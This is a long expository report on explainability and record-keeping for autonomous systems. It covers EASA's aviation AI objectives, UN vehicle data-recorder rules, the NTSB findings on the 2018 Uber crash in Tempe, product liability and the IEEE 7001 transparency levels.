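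The next group of objectives concerns when to rely on the system. EXP-04 requires the system to indicate its confidence in the output, based on actual measurements or on a quantified level of uncertainty. EXP-05 requires it to monitor whether its inputs lie within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution. For example, a crosswind of 25 knots and a temperature of minus 10 degrees may each fall within the permitted range, while the training data contain hardly any landings with both. EXP-06 and EXP-07 require similar monitoring of the outputs and of the confidence in them, and EXP-08 requires a record of the results. For the end user, EXP-18 adds training and procedures for responding to these monitors, and EXP-19 adds timely information about unsafe operating conditions.

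All of this helps a pilot judge whether to trust the program's choice of airport B, which is often more urgent than knowing why the program chose it, though it doesn't show her why. A warning that tonight's weather lies outside the program's domain gives her a reason to plan the diversion herself, even if nobody can say how the program ranked the airports. The confidence figure is the weak point, because a network may mistake steam for a pedestrian with 97 per cent confidence and so mislead the supervisor just when he needs the figure. A figure of 90 per cent is useful only if the program is right in about nine out of ten such cases, and an applicant can check that only for conditions on which it has data.

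EXP-09 requires a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour after the event. EASA expects airlines to use the data to monitor safe operation, manufacturers to detect gradual departures from expected behaviour, and official investigators to reconstruct accidents. Recording should start no later than the system does and continue for as long as it operates. An investigator must be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and identify when cooperation between the person and the system broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of the workstation. On an aircraft, the memory must survive a crash. If the captain rejects airport B and lands at A, the investigator needs a record of the advice, the reasons the crew saw, and when they saw them.

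### What pilots and controllers need

EXP-10 requires the applicant to characterise the end user's need for an explanation of each output relevant to a task. EXP-11 requires the explanation to be presented in a clear and unambiguous form. EXP-12 requires it to be relevant, which EASA defines as allowing the receiver to assess whether the decision is appropriate. "Airport B offers the best overall outcome" is clear but fails EXP-12, because the captain cannot use it to assess the decision. "The hospital near A has no cardiac unit, according to the airline's medical service at 21:40" gives her a fact that she can check by radio.

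EASA says an explanation can include the goal of the action, the assumptions behind the training, the usual reasoning and the weight of each factor, the circumstances the system considered, any trade-off between cost and risk, and the sources of the data. An explanation with all of these would be far too long for a crew with a sick passenger. EXP-13 therefore requires the applicant to set the level of detail according to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the general trust in the system, and EXP-14 lets users adjust it where the system allows customisation.

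Trust is the questionable item in that list. The agency reasons that a user who trusts the system may accept fewer details, while one who distrusts it may ask for more. People may well behave this way, but it is a poor design rule because a pilot who trusts the program too much is most likely to miss its mistakes, and she would get the least information to find them. The paper does say that a useful explanation need not increase trust, for instance when it warns of a malfunction.

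EXP-15 requires the applicant to define when explanations become available, and EXP-16 requires further detail on request. Explanation begins before the flight, in training. A pilot who has learned how the program works can often work out its reasons herself, which EASA calls latent explainability. In flight, the system should inform the crew before it takes any action that affects the conduct of the operation. For example, it should tell them before it lowers the undercarriage, because this changes the aircraft's performance. In a time-critical situation, the explanation can wait, because the crew gain nothing from receiving it in real time.

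### The need at each level of automation

How much explanation the end user needs depends, in EASA's scheme, on how the human and the machine divide authority.

| Level | Division of authority, with an example | Explanation for the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system sharpens what the human perceives, such as an enhanced traffic display | No more than with existing systems |
| 1B | The system proposes and the human decides, such as a recommended diversion | Enough to support the human's decision |
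| 2A | The system carries out agreed tasks under human oversight, such as configuring the aircraft for landing | Enough to cooperate, weighed against the effort of taking it in |
| 2B | Human and system share a goal and adjust their plans together, such as a virtual co-pilot | Enough to negotiate and argue towards that goal |
| 3A | The system acts alone and the human can override it, such as several drones under one person on the ground | Enough to decide when to override |
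| 3B | The system acts with no human involved, such as a fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no end user |

The last row follows from the definitions, because operational explainability serves an end user and Level 3B has none. The agency still expects engineers, authorities and investigators to need explanations at every level. Passengers, however, are not end users in this sense, and neither is a driver who rear-ends a driverless vehicle.

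The need for supervision therefore doesn't justify requiring explanations from the machines with the most authority. The case for making those machines explainable has to rest on the needs of investigators or of the people the machines may harm. The delivery vehicle is closest to Level 3A, where the human's position is most awkward. A person who looks after several machines without watching any of them continuously doesn't know what led up to each problem and has to catch up within seconds. EASA's entry for this level calls for an "appropriate level of explanation or information" but doesn't define what is appropriate.

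At the bottom of the scale, EASA considers existing rules sufficient, at least in the cockpit. CS 25.1302, a certification specification for large aeroplanes, already requires flight-deck equipment that limits crew errors and helps crews manage those that still occur. Air traffic control has no equivalent. The EU regulation on it requires a safety assessment when equipment changes, but EASA found no requirement in it to consider human factors in the equipment's design. An explainability rule for controllers' tools would therefore have fewer existing requirements to build on.

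### Learning assurance and the validity of explanations

EASA makes learning assurance a prerequisite for explainability because, without confidence in a system's performance and intended behaviour, "AI explainability is impractical." Suppose the diversion program truthfully reports that airport B scored higher for medical care. If nobody has established that these scores predict anything, the crew learn how the program reached its answer but still don't know whether to follow it. Explanations can help a person find the occasional error in a generally reliable system, but they cannot make an unreliable system fit to use.

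Explainability in turn supports learning assurance, because a method that exposes bias may find a fault that the tests missed. The paper concedes that learning assurance may not make the inside of a complex network transparent enough, and that applicants may not always be able to open the "black box". They then have to deal with the remaining risk by other means. To limit the risk, the agency will initially not accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, in software or hardware at the two highest assurance levels for airborne equipment, where errors could contribute to the most severe failures.

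EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that the explanation for each output relevant to the task is valid. The paper lists validity as one of five attributes that should make explainability measurable. The others are understandability, relevance, level of abstraction and timeliness. The paper describes anticipated means of compliance (ways for an applicant to show that it has met an objective) for these four but not for validity, which the section containing EXP-17 also does not define.

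This is a serious omission, because an explanation can satisfy every other objective and still be false. Suppose the program displays "strong crosswind at A" but ranked B first because crews in the training data usually went there. The captain checks the wind, finds that it is strong and accepts the advice, but she has confirmed only the weather report and learned nothing about why the program chose B. If validity means faithfulness, an applicant would have to show that the displayed reason influenced the ranking, for example by rerunning the program with calm wind at A.

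EASA could not easily have filled the gap from existing research. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), by a working group of the French research project DEEL, had listed the same problem as open, with questions about when an explanation is acceptable, how to measure confidence in one, and to what extent certification needs explainability.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) concerns a project in the United Kingdom that uses a digital twin (a detailed simulation) of the country's en-route airspace, in which AI agents direct the traffic. The agents must display their plans for human experts to assess, because planning is a key skill in controllers' basic training. The simulation can show these plans as flight strips, the short records that controllers keep for each aircraft. The project follows EXP-09 for its logs and EXP-12 for the content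 of explanations. For EXP-17, it expects the experts' assessments to provide validity.

An experienced controller can judge whether a plan is sensible, but that does not establish whether the plan produced the agent's instructions. An assessor can compare a displayed plan with what the agent does next, but cannot check a displayed reason, such as the crosswind at airport A, as simply. If the strip shows a descent and the agent orders a climb with no change in the traffic, something is wrong with the explanation.

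### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

On 10 November 2025, EASA took a first step from guidance towards rules with NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment on AI trustworthiness. EASA's summary describes the proposal as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act for the aviation domains in Article 108, with possible extension to other domains later. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people, so it leaves out Level 3. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual domains.

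The proposal still links explanation to supervision. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA describes operational explainability and human-centred design as key to ensuring that operators understand a system's limits and can intervene safely. Some objectives seem to have moved out of ethics. In slides inviting comments on the proposal, EASA shows over-reliance moving to human factors and an objective about people's interaction with AI moving to explainability. The proposal also forbids systems from continuing to learn in service, which should help pilots because what they learned about a system in training stays true until the manufacturer issues a documented update.

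The European Cockpit Association (ECA) told Halldale that black-box systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical use, and that humans must remain the sole decision-makers. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), produced with the international pilots' federation IFALPA, similarly calls for explainable systems and for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable a system is. Pilots do not follow the code of a conventional autopilot either, so the demand for explainability is most persuasive if it means that somebody, such as an engineer or an investigator, should be able to trace a failure.

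In June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to symbolic AI, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), and Level 3, including operations in which the human is remote or absent. An unofficial blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that the proposal still separates development explainability from operational explainability. It also describes two new forms of oversight for Level 3, which the agency intends as ways to satisfy Article 14. Remote oversight has a person intervene only when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight replaces the person with a separate, independent system.

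A remote supervisor who intervenes only when alerted cannot catch an error that the system fails to detect. The Waymo vehicle that passed a school bus in Austin sent a remote agent a question about the bus's signals. If its software had misread the signals without registering any uncertainty, nobody would have had the chance to correct it.

Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with Article 14, which requires effective oversight by natural persons. Aviation rules need only take the article into account, so the agency may be able to allow delegation, but it would leave humans little ability to disregard or reverse an output. The explanations would also have to take another form, because an automatic overseer could use the confidence figures and domain limits of EXP-04 to EXP-07 directly and would have no use for clear sentences.

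EASA's public summaries report no progress on showing that an explanation is valid. Neither its announcement of Issue 03 nor its summary of the NPA mentions a method, although texts that short might well omit one. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA asks for a level of explanation that suits the safety and operational context. That condition concerns how useful an explanation is and doesn't require it to be true.

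Little of this binds the industry as a whole yet. Issue 02 states that it is not definitive guidance, Issue 03 is a draft, and the NPA is a proposal. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* reports that ED-324, an industry standard for AI in aviation, was still in development in mid-2026, with a target date of December. However, according to its AI roadmap, EASA already applies its first two concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular product. A company that seeks approval for a diversion program may therefore have to meet explainability objectives that no general rule contains. More autonomous systems are less urgent. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that the agency expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and none at Level 3B until 2050.

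### Operator interfaces in US weapon systems

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. The US Department of Defense has written far shorter requirements for its own systems in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

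These provisions cover what the system is doing and how to stop it, but they do not require a reason for each choice of target. The directive relies mainly on training and on rigorous testing under realistic conditions to provide confidence that a weapon will behave as intended. It also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, under which personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, but that is general knowledge of the kind EASA calls latent explainability. An operator whose display marks a truck as hostile would know that the weapon is ready and how to switch it off, but might not know whether the software had based that label on a gun barrel or a length of pipe.

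## Records that let investigators explain an accident

An accident investigator has more time than a supervisor but arrives after the scene has changed. By the time she asks why the delivery vehicle braked, the steam has cleared, the supervisor only half remembers his screen, and the company may have installed new software. Autonomous systems should therefore be required to keep records that let someone independent of the manufacturer reconstruct what the system sensed, decided and did. Otherwise nobody can remove the cause from the rest of the fleet or establish who should pay.

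Recorders can store events and the software's reasons for its actions. An event record shows whether a person or the software was driving, when control passed between them, and when the brakes came on, with entries such as "Emergency stop, 09:14:07". A record of reasons shows what the software detected, how it labelled each object, where it expected the object to go and which manoeuvres it considered. One entry might read "Pedestrian ahead, predicted to stay in lane, gentle stop rejected". The event record may be enough to decide whether a person or a machine was in charge, but an engineer who wants to stop the vehicle from braking for steam also needs the reasons.

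Even who was driving can be hard to determine. The case study in *xAI*, a University of Ottawa thesis, is a series of crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot disengaged shortly before the car hit a stationary emergency vehicle. A recorder that stored only the car's state at impact would show that a human was driving, although the human might not have had time to reach the brake.

### What the rules require systems to record

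Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people monitor the system in use and identify situations in which it may present a risk. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An investigator could use them to learn that the program matched a man's face to a suspect's, but not why. Providers and deployers must keep their logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed all these duties to December 2027 or later, and they will apply to road vehicles only through that sector's own rules.

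Those sector rules are more specific. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver attends to something else. It requires a data storage system for automated driving, which records each activation and deactivation, each request for the driver to take over, the start and end of emergency manoeuvres, serious failures and detected collisions. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to within a second and a reason, but the reason is only a category such as "driver braked". These records show whether the driver or the system was in charge. If the delivery vehicle had carried such a recorder, the investigator would know when the emergency stop began and ended, but the record would contain no information about the steam.

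In June 2026 the UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully self-driving vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two parallel texts, a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation 185, because countries belong to different vehicle treaties. Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after their approval. A United Nations (2026) treaty notice of 30 July gave the parties six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

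The new rules require a vehicle to drive at least as well as a competent human. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's commentary, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. An investigator can also use it as a record, written before any accident, of what the manufacturer assumed about the road. If the delivery vehicle's safety case doesn't cover steam, the investigator can find that gap before reading any logs.

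Every vehicle under the new rules must also have a data storage system. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a working text that keeps the time-stamped events, including each exit from the operational design domain, and adds continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors around a trigger such as a collision. In April 2026 the drafting group proposed requiring camera images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)), though experts amended the recording specifications again before the vote. Images would let the investigator see the steam, but she would still need the label "pedestrian" to know how the software classified it. In February the group approved definitions for detected objects (GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026)), so recorders may eventually hold some of this information.

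GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists data storage among the provisions that need amendment or improvement, and remote assistance among the subjects that the first versions do not address. The omission of remote assistance matters because a recorder that covered only the vehicle could miss what the remote agent in the Austin school bus case saw before answering.

National rules differ in what they cover first. China's mandatory standard GB 44497-2024, which has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026, mainly covers what the recording device records, how investigators read it, and how it resists tampering and survives a crash. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves the details of data collection to regulations and mainly sets out the duties of people and organisations. It makes a company answerable for how each authorised vehicle drives, makes it an offence to give false safety information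 or withhold it, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, without establishing blame.

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka had proposed a more general device in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the equivalent of a flight data recorder for every robot and autonomous system. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant data about the system's internal state. Their model was commercial aviation, where public trust depends partly on thorough and visible accident investigation. The proposal is more ambitious than Regulation 157 because the internal data could include the decisions the software made between sensing and acting. EASA's recording objective for aircraft has a similar aim, and IEEE 7001 sets graded levels of transparency for investigators.

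### The last six seconds in Tempe

US investigators had an unusually full record of this kind after a fatal crash in 2018. On the evening of 18 March, a modified Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the software recorded as the car approached her at about 44 miles per hour.

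| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
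| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the vehicle's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

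The software detected the woman early and tracked her until the crash, but it never labelled her a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross. Whenever an object's label changed, the software predicted its path from assumptions about the new label, without using the object's earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane, and that an unknown object would stay still. As the woman walked steadily across the road, the software therefore treated her as a series of new objects and did not predict that any of them would enter the vehicle's path.

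The software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, during which it was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it did not yet alert her. After that second, even the hardest braking Uber allowed the software, 7 metres per second squared, could no longer prevent a collision. The design did not permit hard braking just to make a collision less severe, so the software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently. The vehicle hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

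The vehicle was already slowing 1.5 seconds before impact because of a plan its software had made 3.6 seconds before impact to slow for a right turn at the next junction. An event recorder would have captured the deceleration but not its cause, so an investigator could easily have mistaken it for a late reaction to the pedestrian.

### What the logs could not explain

The logs recorded the times, speeds, labels, predicted paths and plans, and showed that the system had reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. An investigator could see from the logs alone that the tracking history was unavailable after each change of label, but needed to know the design to tell that this was a rule rather than a fault. Uber told investigators that it used the one-second suppression because it feared false alarms would make the vehicle perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

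The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking left no data on the approach because both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber explained that their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals. Volvo also had not designed the brake module to choose between competing commands.

Video from inside the vehicle showed that the operator had spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down towards the centre console. She said she had been attending to the tablet that operators used to communicate with the system, but the tablet's data showed no interaction before the crash, and records from content providers showed that her phone had been streaming video. Witnesses also gave investigators information that the logs lacked. Supervisors said they rarely reviewed the video of operators, and operators said they occasionally met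 pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber's vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times.

The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators had contributed. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. A recorder that saved only the last seven seconds would have captured every label change in the table but missed most of the video of the operator and all of the company's decisions.

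The investigation was not fully independent of Uber. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber provided the summary of the data and a playback of the sensor information, and the group that examined the automation consisted of a board investigator, Uber's chief of staff and a director from Volvo. Investigators could check part of the data against Volvo's standard control modules, which had separately recorded the vehicle's motion around the impact, and the two sources agreed. But those modules held no copy of Uber's labels and predictions, so the table's most useful column for explaining the accident relies on data from the company under investigation. Nothing suggests that Uber altered them. If the vehicle had carried a protected recorder with a standard format, the board would not have had to rely on the company's cooperation.

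The records also made it possible to test what would have prevented the death. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own safety systems active. The vehicle avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results assume ideal sensors and come from the manufacturer, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reconstructed the scene on a closed course with a standard XC90. That car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber reran the crash with its September 2018 software and found that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

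By then Uber had changed the features that the timeline exposed. Its software now kept an object's history when the label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, no longer suppressed braking, and could brake to soften an unavoidable collision. These fixes are the best evidence for requiring a record of reasons. An event log would have shown only that the software was driving and did not brake. Engineers working from that log might have improved the pedestrian detector but kept the rule that discarded an object's history when its label changed.

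### What a court needs to establish

A safety investigation does not decide who is liable for damages. The National Transportation Safety Board assigns no fault, and US law forbids parties to use its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. The ban does not cover investigators' factual reports, but a claimant still has to prove her own case.

In *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers*, Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger derive the explanations a court needs from what a claimant has to prove. A claimant suing a manufacturer generally has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A claimant suing a user usually has to show that the user was at fault, meaning that they breached a duty of care, and that the breach caused the harm. In some countries the user of a motor vehicle is liable without fault, so the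 claimant only has to prove harm and causation.

In the case of the woman who ran into the delivery vehicle, the defect might be a network trained on too few examples of steam, or a planner that ignored cars close behind. One log would help show what happened that morning. To judge whether the product was defective, the court may also need the whole fleet's failure rate, since one needless stop in ten million junctions is different from one every cold morning. To prove causation, she must show that the needless stop contributed to the crash. The manufacturer will reply that she was driving too close, and the continuous record of the vehicle's motion may settle that argument better than any explanation of the neural network.

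The supervisor's fault depends on what he knew and could do. If she claims that he should have sent the vehicle on before she reached it, the court would have to establish whether he could override the stop and what his screen showed him at the time. Buiten and colleagues call this a second-order explanation, because the court asks what explanation someone else received. If the system discards the messages it generates for its supervisor, neither side can prove what he saw.

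They also want to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody knows why a system acted because it is artificial intelligence. A manufacturer should at least have to explain how it dealt with the unpredictability. More ambitiously, they suggest that if a reasonable alternative design would have been easier to explain, a court might count that in favour of finding a defect. That would reward explainable design, but it needs care because the more explainable vehicle could crash more often.

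The law can also make up for missing explanations by changing who has to prove what. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. The court can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely. These rules give manufacturers a financial reason to keep records that could clear them. Claimants ordinarily have three years to bring a claim, so a company that deletes its logs after six months, the minimum under the AI Act, may lose evidence it needs to defend itself.

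Buiten and colleagues concede that a court may not always need to understand in detail what happened. It may only need to know whether the manufacturer tested the system for the conditions and marketed it responsibly. If the company sold the delivery vehicle for use in cities but never tested it in steam, a judge could find the company liable without knowing how the network mistook steam for a person.

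### When a neural network records no reasons

Critics of recording requirements object that a log of a neural network contains inputs and outputs but no reasons. Uber's 2018 software was comparatively easy to investigate because separate stages detected objects, labelled them, predicted their paths and planned a response, and each stage left an intermediate result. An end-to-end system uses one network trained to turn sensor data directly into driving commands, and that network need not produce labels or predicted paths. A timeline of the same crash might then contain only images, speeds and commands, without the intermediate results that revealed the fault in Uber's design.

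The objection is partly right, but it also applies to the Tempe investigation, which succeeded anyway. Nobody established why the software labelled a woman with a bicycle a vehicle. The board accepted that identifying objects is difficult for any automated system and asked why a mistaken label could have such serious consequences. It traced them to rules that people had written and to the absence of other safeguards. Investigators can ask the same question about a vehicle with an end-to-end network and check, for example, whether it had an independent emergency brake and whether anyone had tested it at night. They can still read the company's documents and interview its employees, although they lose the intermediate results.

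Investigators can also experiment. If the recorder has kept the exact sensor data and the software version, an engineer can rerun the delivery vehicle's approach with the steam removed from the images. If the software no longer brakes, she has good evidence that the steam caused the braking, without looking inside the network. She can then add steam to images of other junctions to find out how widespread the problem is. An ordinary video is not enough for these tests because its compressed images may differ from those the network received. The recording may also need to be longer than seven seconds if the network carries information forward from earlier images.

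Such an experiment can still mislead, because removing the steam may also remove a shadow or change the brightness of the road, and the network may have responded to one of those instead. Buiten and colleagues caution that techniques of this kind do not yet satisfactorily separate causes from correlations. An engineer can reduce the doubt by varying the shadow and the brightness separately, but this requires the manufacturer's software, so an investigator without the legal power to obtain it cannot repeat the test.

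Another response is to have the system produce an explanation and store it with the data. *Practical guidance* (Omeiza and Kunze) describes methods that generate explanations from a vehicle's perception and action data. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports on work by the robotaxi developer Motional and MIT on a car that stops suddenly on a clear road, as the delivery vehicle did. A stored explanation would save an investigator time, but she should check it against the rest of the record, as she would the operator's statement in Tempe. An explanation such as "braked for a pedestrian" is evidence of what the explanation software produced. To find out whether the supposed pedestrian caused the braking, she still needs the original sensor data and a copy of the software that was running that morning.

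## Explainability as a requirement engineers can specify and test

An investigator can rerun the delivery vehicle's software only if somebody required the manufacturer, before the crash, to keep a copy. Requirements engineers work out what a system must do and write it down so that others can build and check it. Many of them think that good explanations depend on such early decisions, and they treat explainability as a quality like reliability. Engineers can't test whether a vehicle is "reliable" until someone sets a target, such as no more than one brake failure in a million hours of city driving. Similarly, if someone specifies what the vehicle must explain, to whom and how well, engineers can design for that, weigh it against cost and speed, and measure the result.

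The comparison with reliability holds for most of this process, but explainability is harder to measure. Engineers can count brake failures, but to find out whether an explanation works they have to test it on people, who differ from one another. Explainability also has a problem that reliability does not, because an explanation is a claim about the system and may be false even if everyone who reads it understands it.

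### Finding out what people need explained

Köhl and colleagues complained that it is often unclear what people mean when they demand explainability. They separated the notions behind such demands and sketched how an engineer might handle them in an imaginary hiring process. A rejected applicant and a recruiter could both ask for an explainable program, the applicant to find grounds for a complaint and the recruiter to learn when to ignore the score. If an engineer writes only "the program shall be explainable", the requirement doesn't specify what either of them needs.

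Asking people directly what they want explained can be unreliable. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes a "why-not mentality" that earlier researchers observed, in which people say yes to any explanation on offer because they don't think of its drawbacks. Researchers have looked for signs of confusion in biometric data instead, but these signals do not yet reliably predict when someone needs an explanation. In an industrial case study that the paper cites, interviews produced the largest number of distinct needs for the time spent, while surveys produced the most needs overall, with many duplicates. Participants also came up with more needs, and more varied ones, when the researchers showed them a list of categories after they had answered freely.

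Engineers can also put people in a situation and ask what they would want to know. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) reports that researchers had earlier done this with 16 stakeholders in nuclear robotics. For the delivery vehicle, an engineer could show supervisors a recording of the stop at the junction, freeze it at the alert and write down their questions. Supervisors would probably come up with "Is anything still there?" sooner this way than if they filled in a questionnaire about the value of explanations.

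### Explanations that harm other qualities

Once engineers know what people need, they have to consider how meeting that need would affect the rest of the system. In *Explainable software systems*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022) catalogued 57 qualities that explainability may affect. They searched the papers from their earlier review for such effects and then held a workshop with seven software engineers, most of them academics. The engineers judged whether each effect would be good or bad before they saw what the literature reported.

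The catalogue lists many qualities that explanations can either improve or harm. Explanations can make a system safer by helping engineers meet safety standards, or more dangerous by distracting a user at a critical moment. They can help people decide more accurately, but they can also persuade people to accept a wrong suggestion. An explanation that shows users how a system protects itself may show attackers how to defeat it. If the delivery vehicle's public messages revealed that it stops for anything the camera labels a pedestrian, even when the radar disagrees, a prankster would know that a cardboard figure might stop it. Explanations can also reduce privacy, because a full explanation may have to disclose somebody's personal data.

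Generating explanations takes memory and computing time, which matters in a vehicle that has to react within fractions of a second. The components that generate them also need maintenance, and each new module may need an explanation of its own. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) repeats the warnings about performance, security and development cost, and adds that an overly complicated explanation can reduce the efficiency and trust it was meant to increase.

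The catalogue works well as a checklist, but it does not show how large or how common any effect is. Chazette and colleagues support each entry with an example from the literature, which they searched up to March 2020. The workshop only weakly confirms the catalogue, because participants accepted every effect from the literature that they had not thought of themselves. Engineers still have to measure the effects in their own system. They may be able to prevent some of them by design, for instance by running the explanation software on a separate processor so that it never delays the brakes.

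*Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022), a review of the field, reports that Köhl and colleagues proposed a diagram called a softgoal interdependency graph to show such conflicts before anyone writes code. Each node is a quality, and the links show which qualities help or hurt one another. In the delivery vehicle's graph, the link from "detailed message" to "fast decision by the supervisor" would have a minus sign, and the engineers would have to decide how much detail to give up.

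That decision depends on what the explanation is for. In *A Means to what End?*, Deters, Droste and Schneider argue that explainability is a means to other goals and can't be evaluated without knowing them. Chazette and colleagues build the same idea into a model of the development process, in which engineers first set objectives and constraints, then choose a design and fix a measure for each design choice. Their example is a maker of fully autonomous cars that wants passengers to understand the navigation. The car reviews the route options before departure and reports changes, accidents and delays on the way. A satisfaction survey is a fair test if the maker's objective is a more pleasant ride, but not if it wants passengers to notice when the car has chosen a bad route, because they can be satisfied without noticing.

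### The levels of IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001, the transparency standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, turns such needs into a scale meant for any autonomous system, from a drone to a loan program. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard and the reasoning behind it. The draft uses "transparency" for much of what other writers call explainability, and defines it as the transfer of information from the system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action, and in a form meaningful to the recipient. The draft reserves "explainability" for the part of transparency that non-experts can use.

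Unlike energy consumption, transparency has no unit of measurement, and the drafters saw this as their main difficulty. But they reasoned that what an investigator can find out about the events leading to an accident ranges from nothing to a detailed timeline, and that one can mark thresholds along such a range. They therefore defined levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups, and wrote each level as a property that an assessor can judge present or absent.

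The five groups are users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For the public, the scale starts with a rule that a machine must identify itself as a machine, then adds warnings and information about the data the machine collects. Certifiers need documents that show how the designer verified and validated the system. At higher levels they may also need the source code and, for a system that learns, the origin of its training data. Lawyers use what the other groups receive and evidence about the company, such as a certificate for its quality management. Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two of the scales, as they apply to robots.

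| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the surroundings before and during an accident and can play them back |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
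| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the last action in text or speech | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | The designers also supply tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also meet the three below it. Uber's test vehicle in Tempe, for example, recorded labels, predicted paths and plans, which is close to level 4, but it would have reached level 2 at most if its log followed no shared standard. The users' levels are not cumulative, so a designer may offer an interactive guide instead of a manual.

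A system complies with the draft standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group, which a robot could do with a good manual. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to say only that a product "is compliant", and want companies to report the level for each group. The standard does not specify which levels a product needs. Those should come from an ethical risk assessment, and a machine that can injure people would normally need higher levels than a toy.

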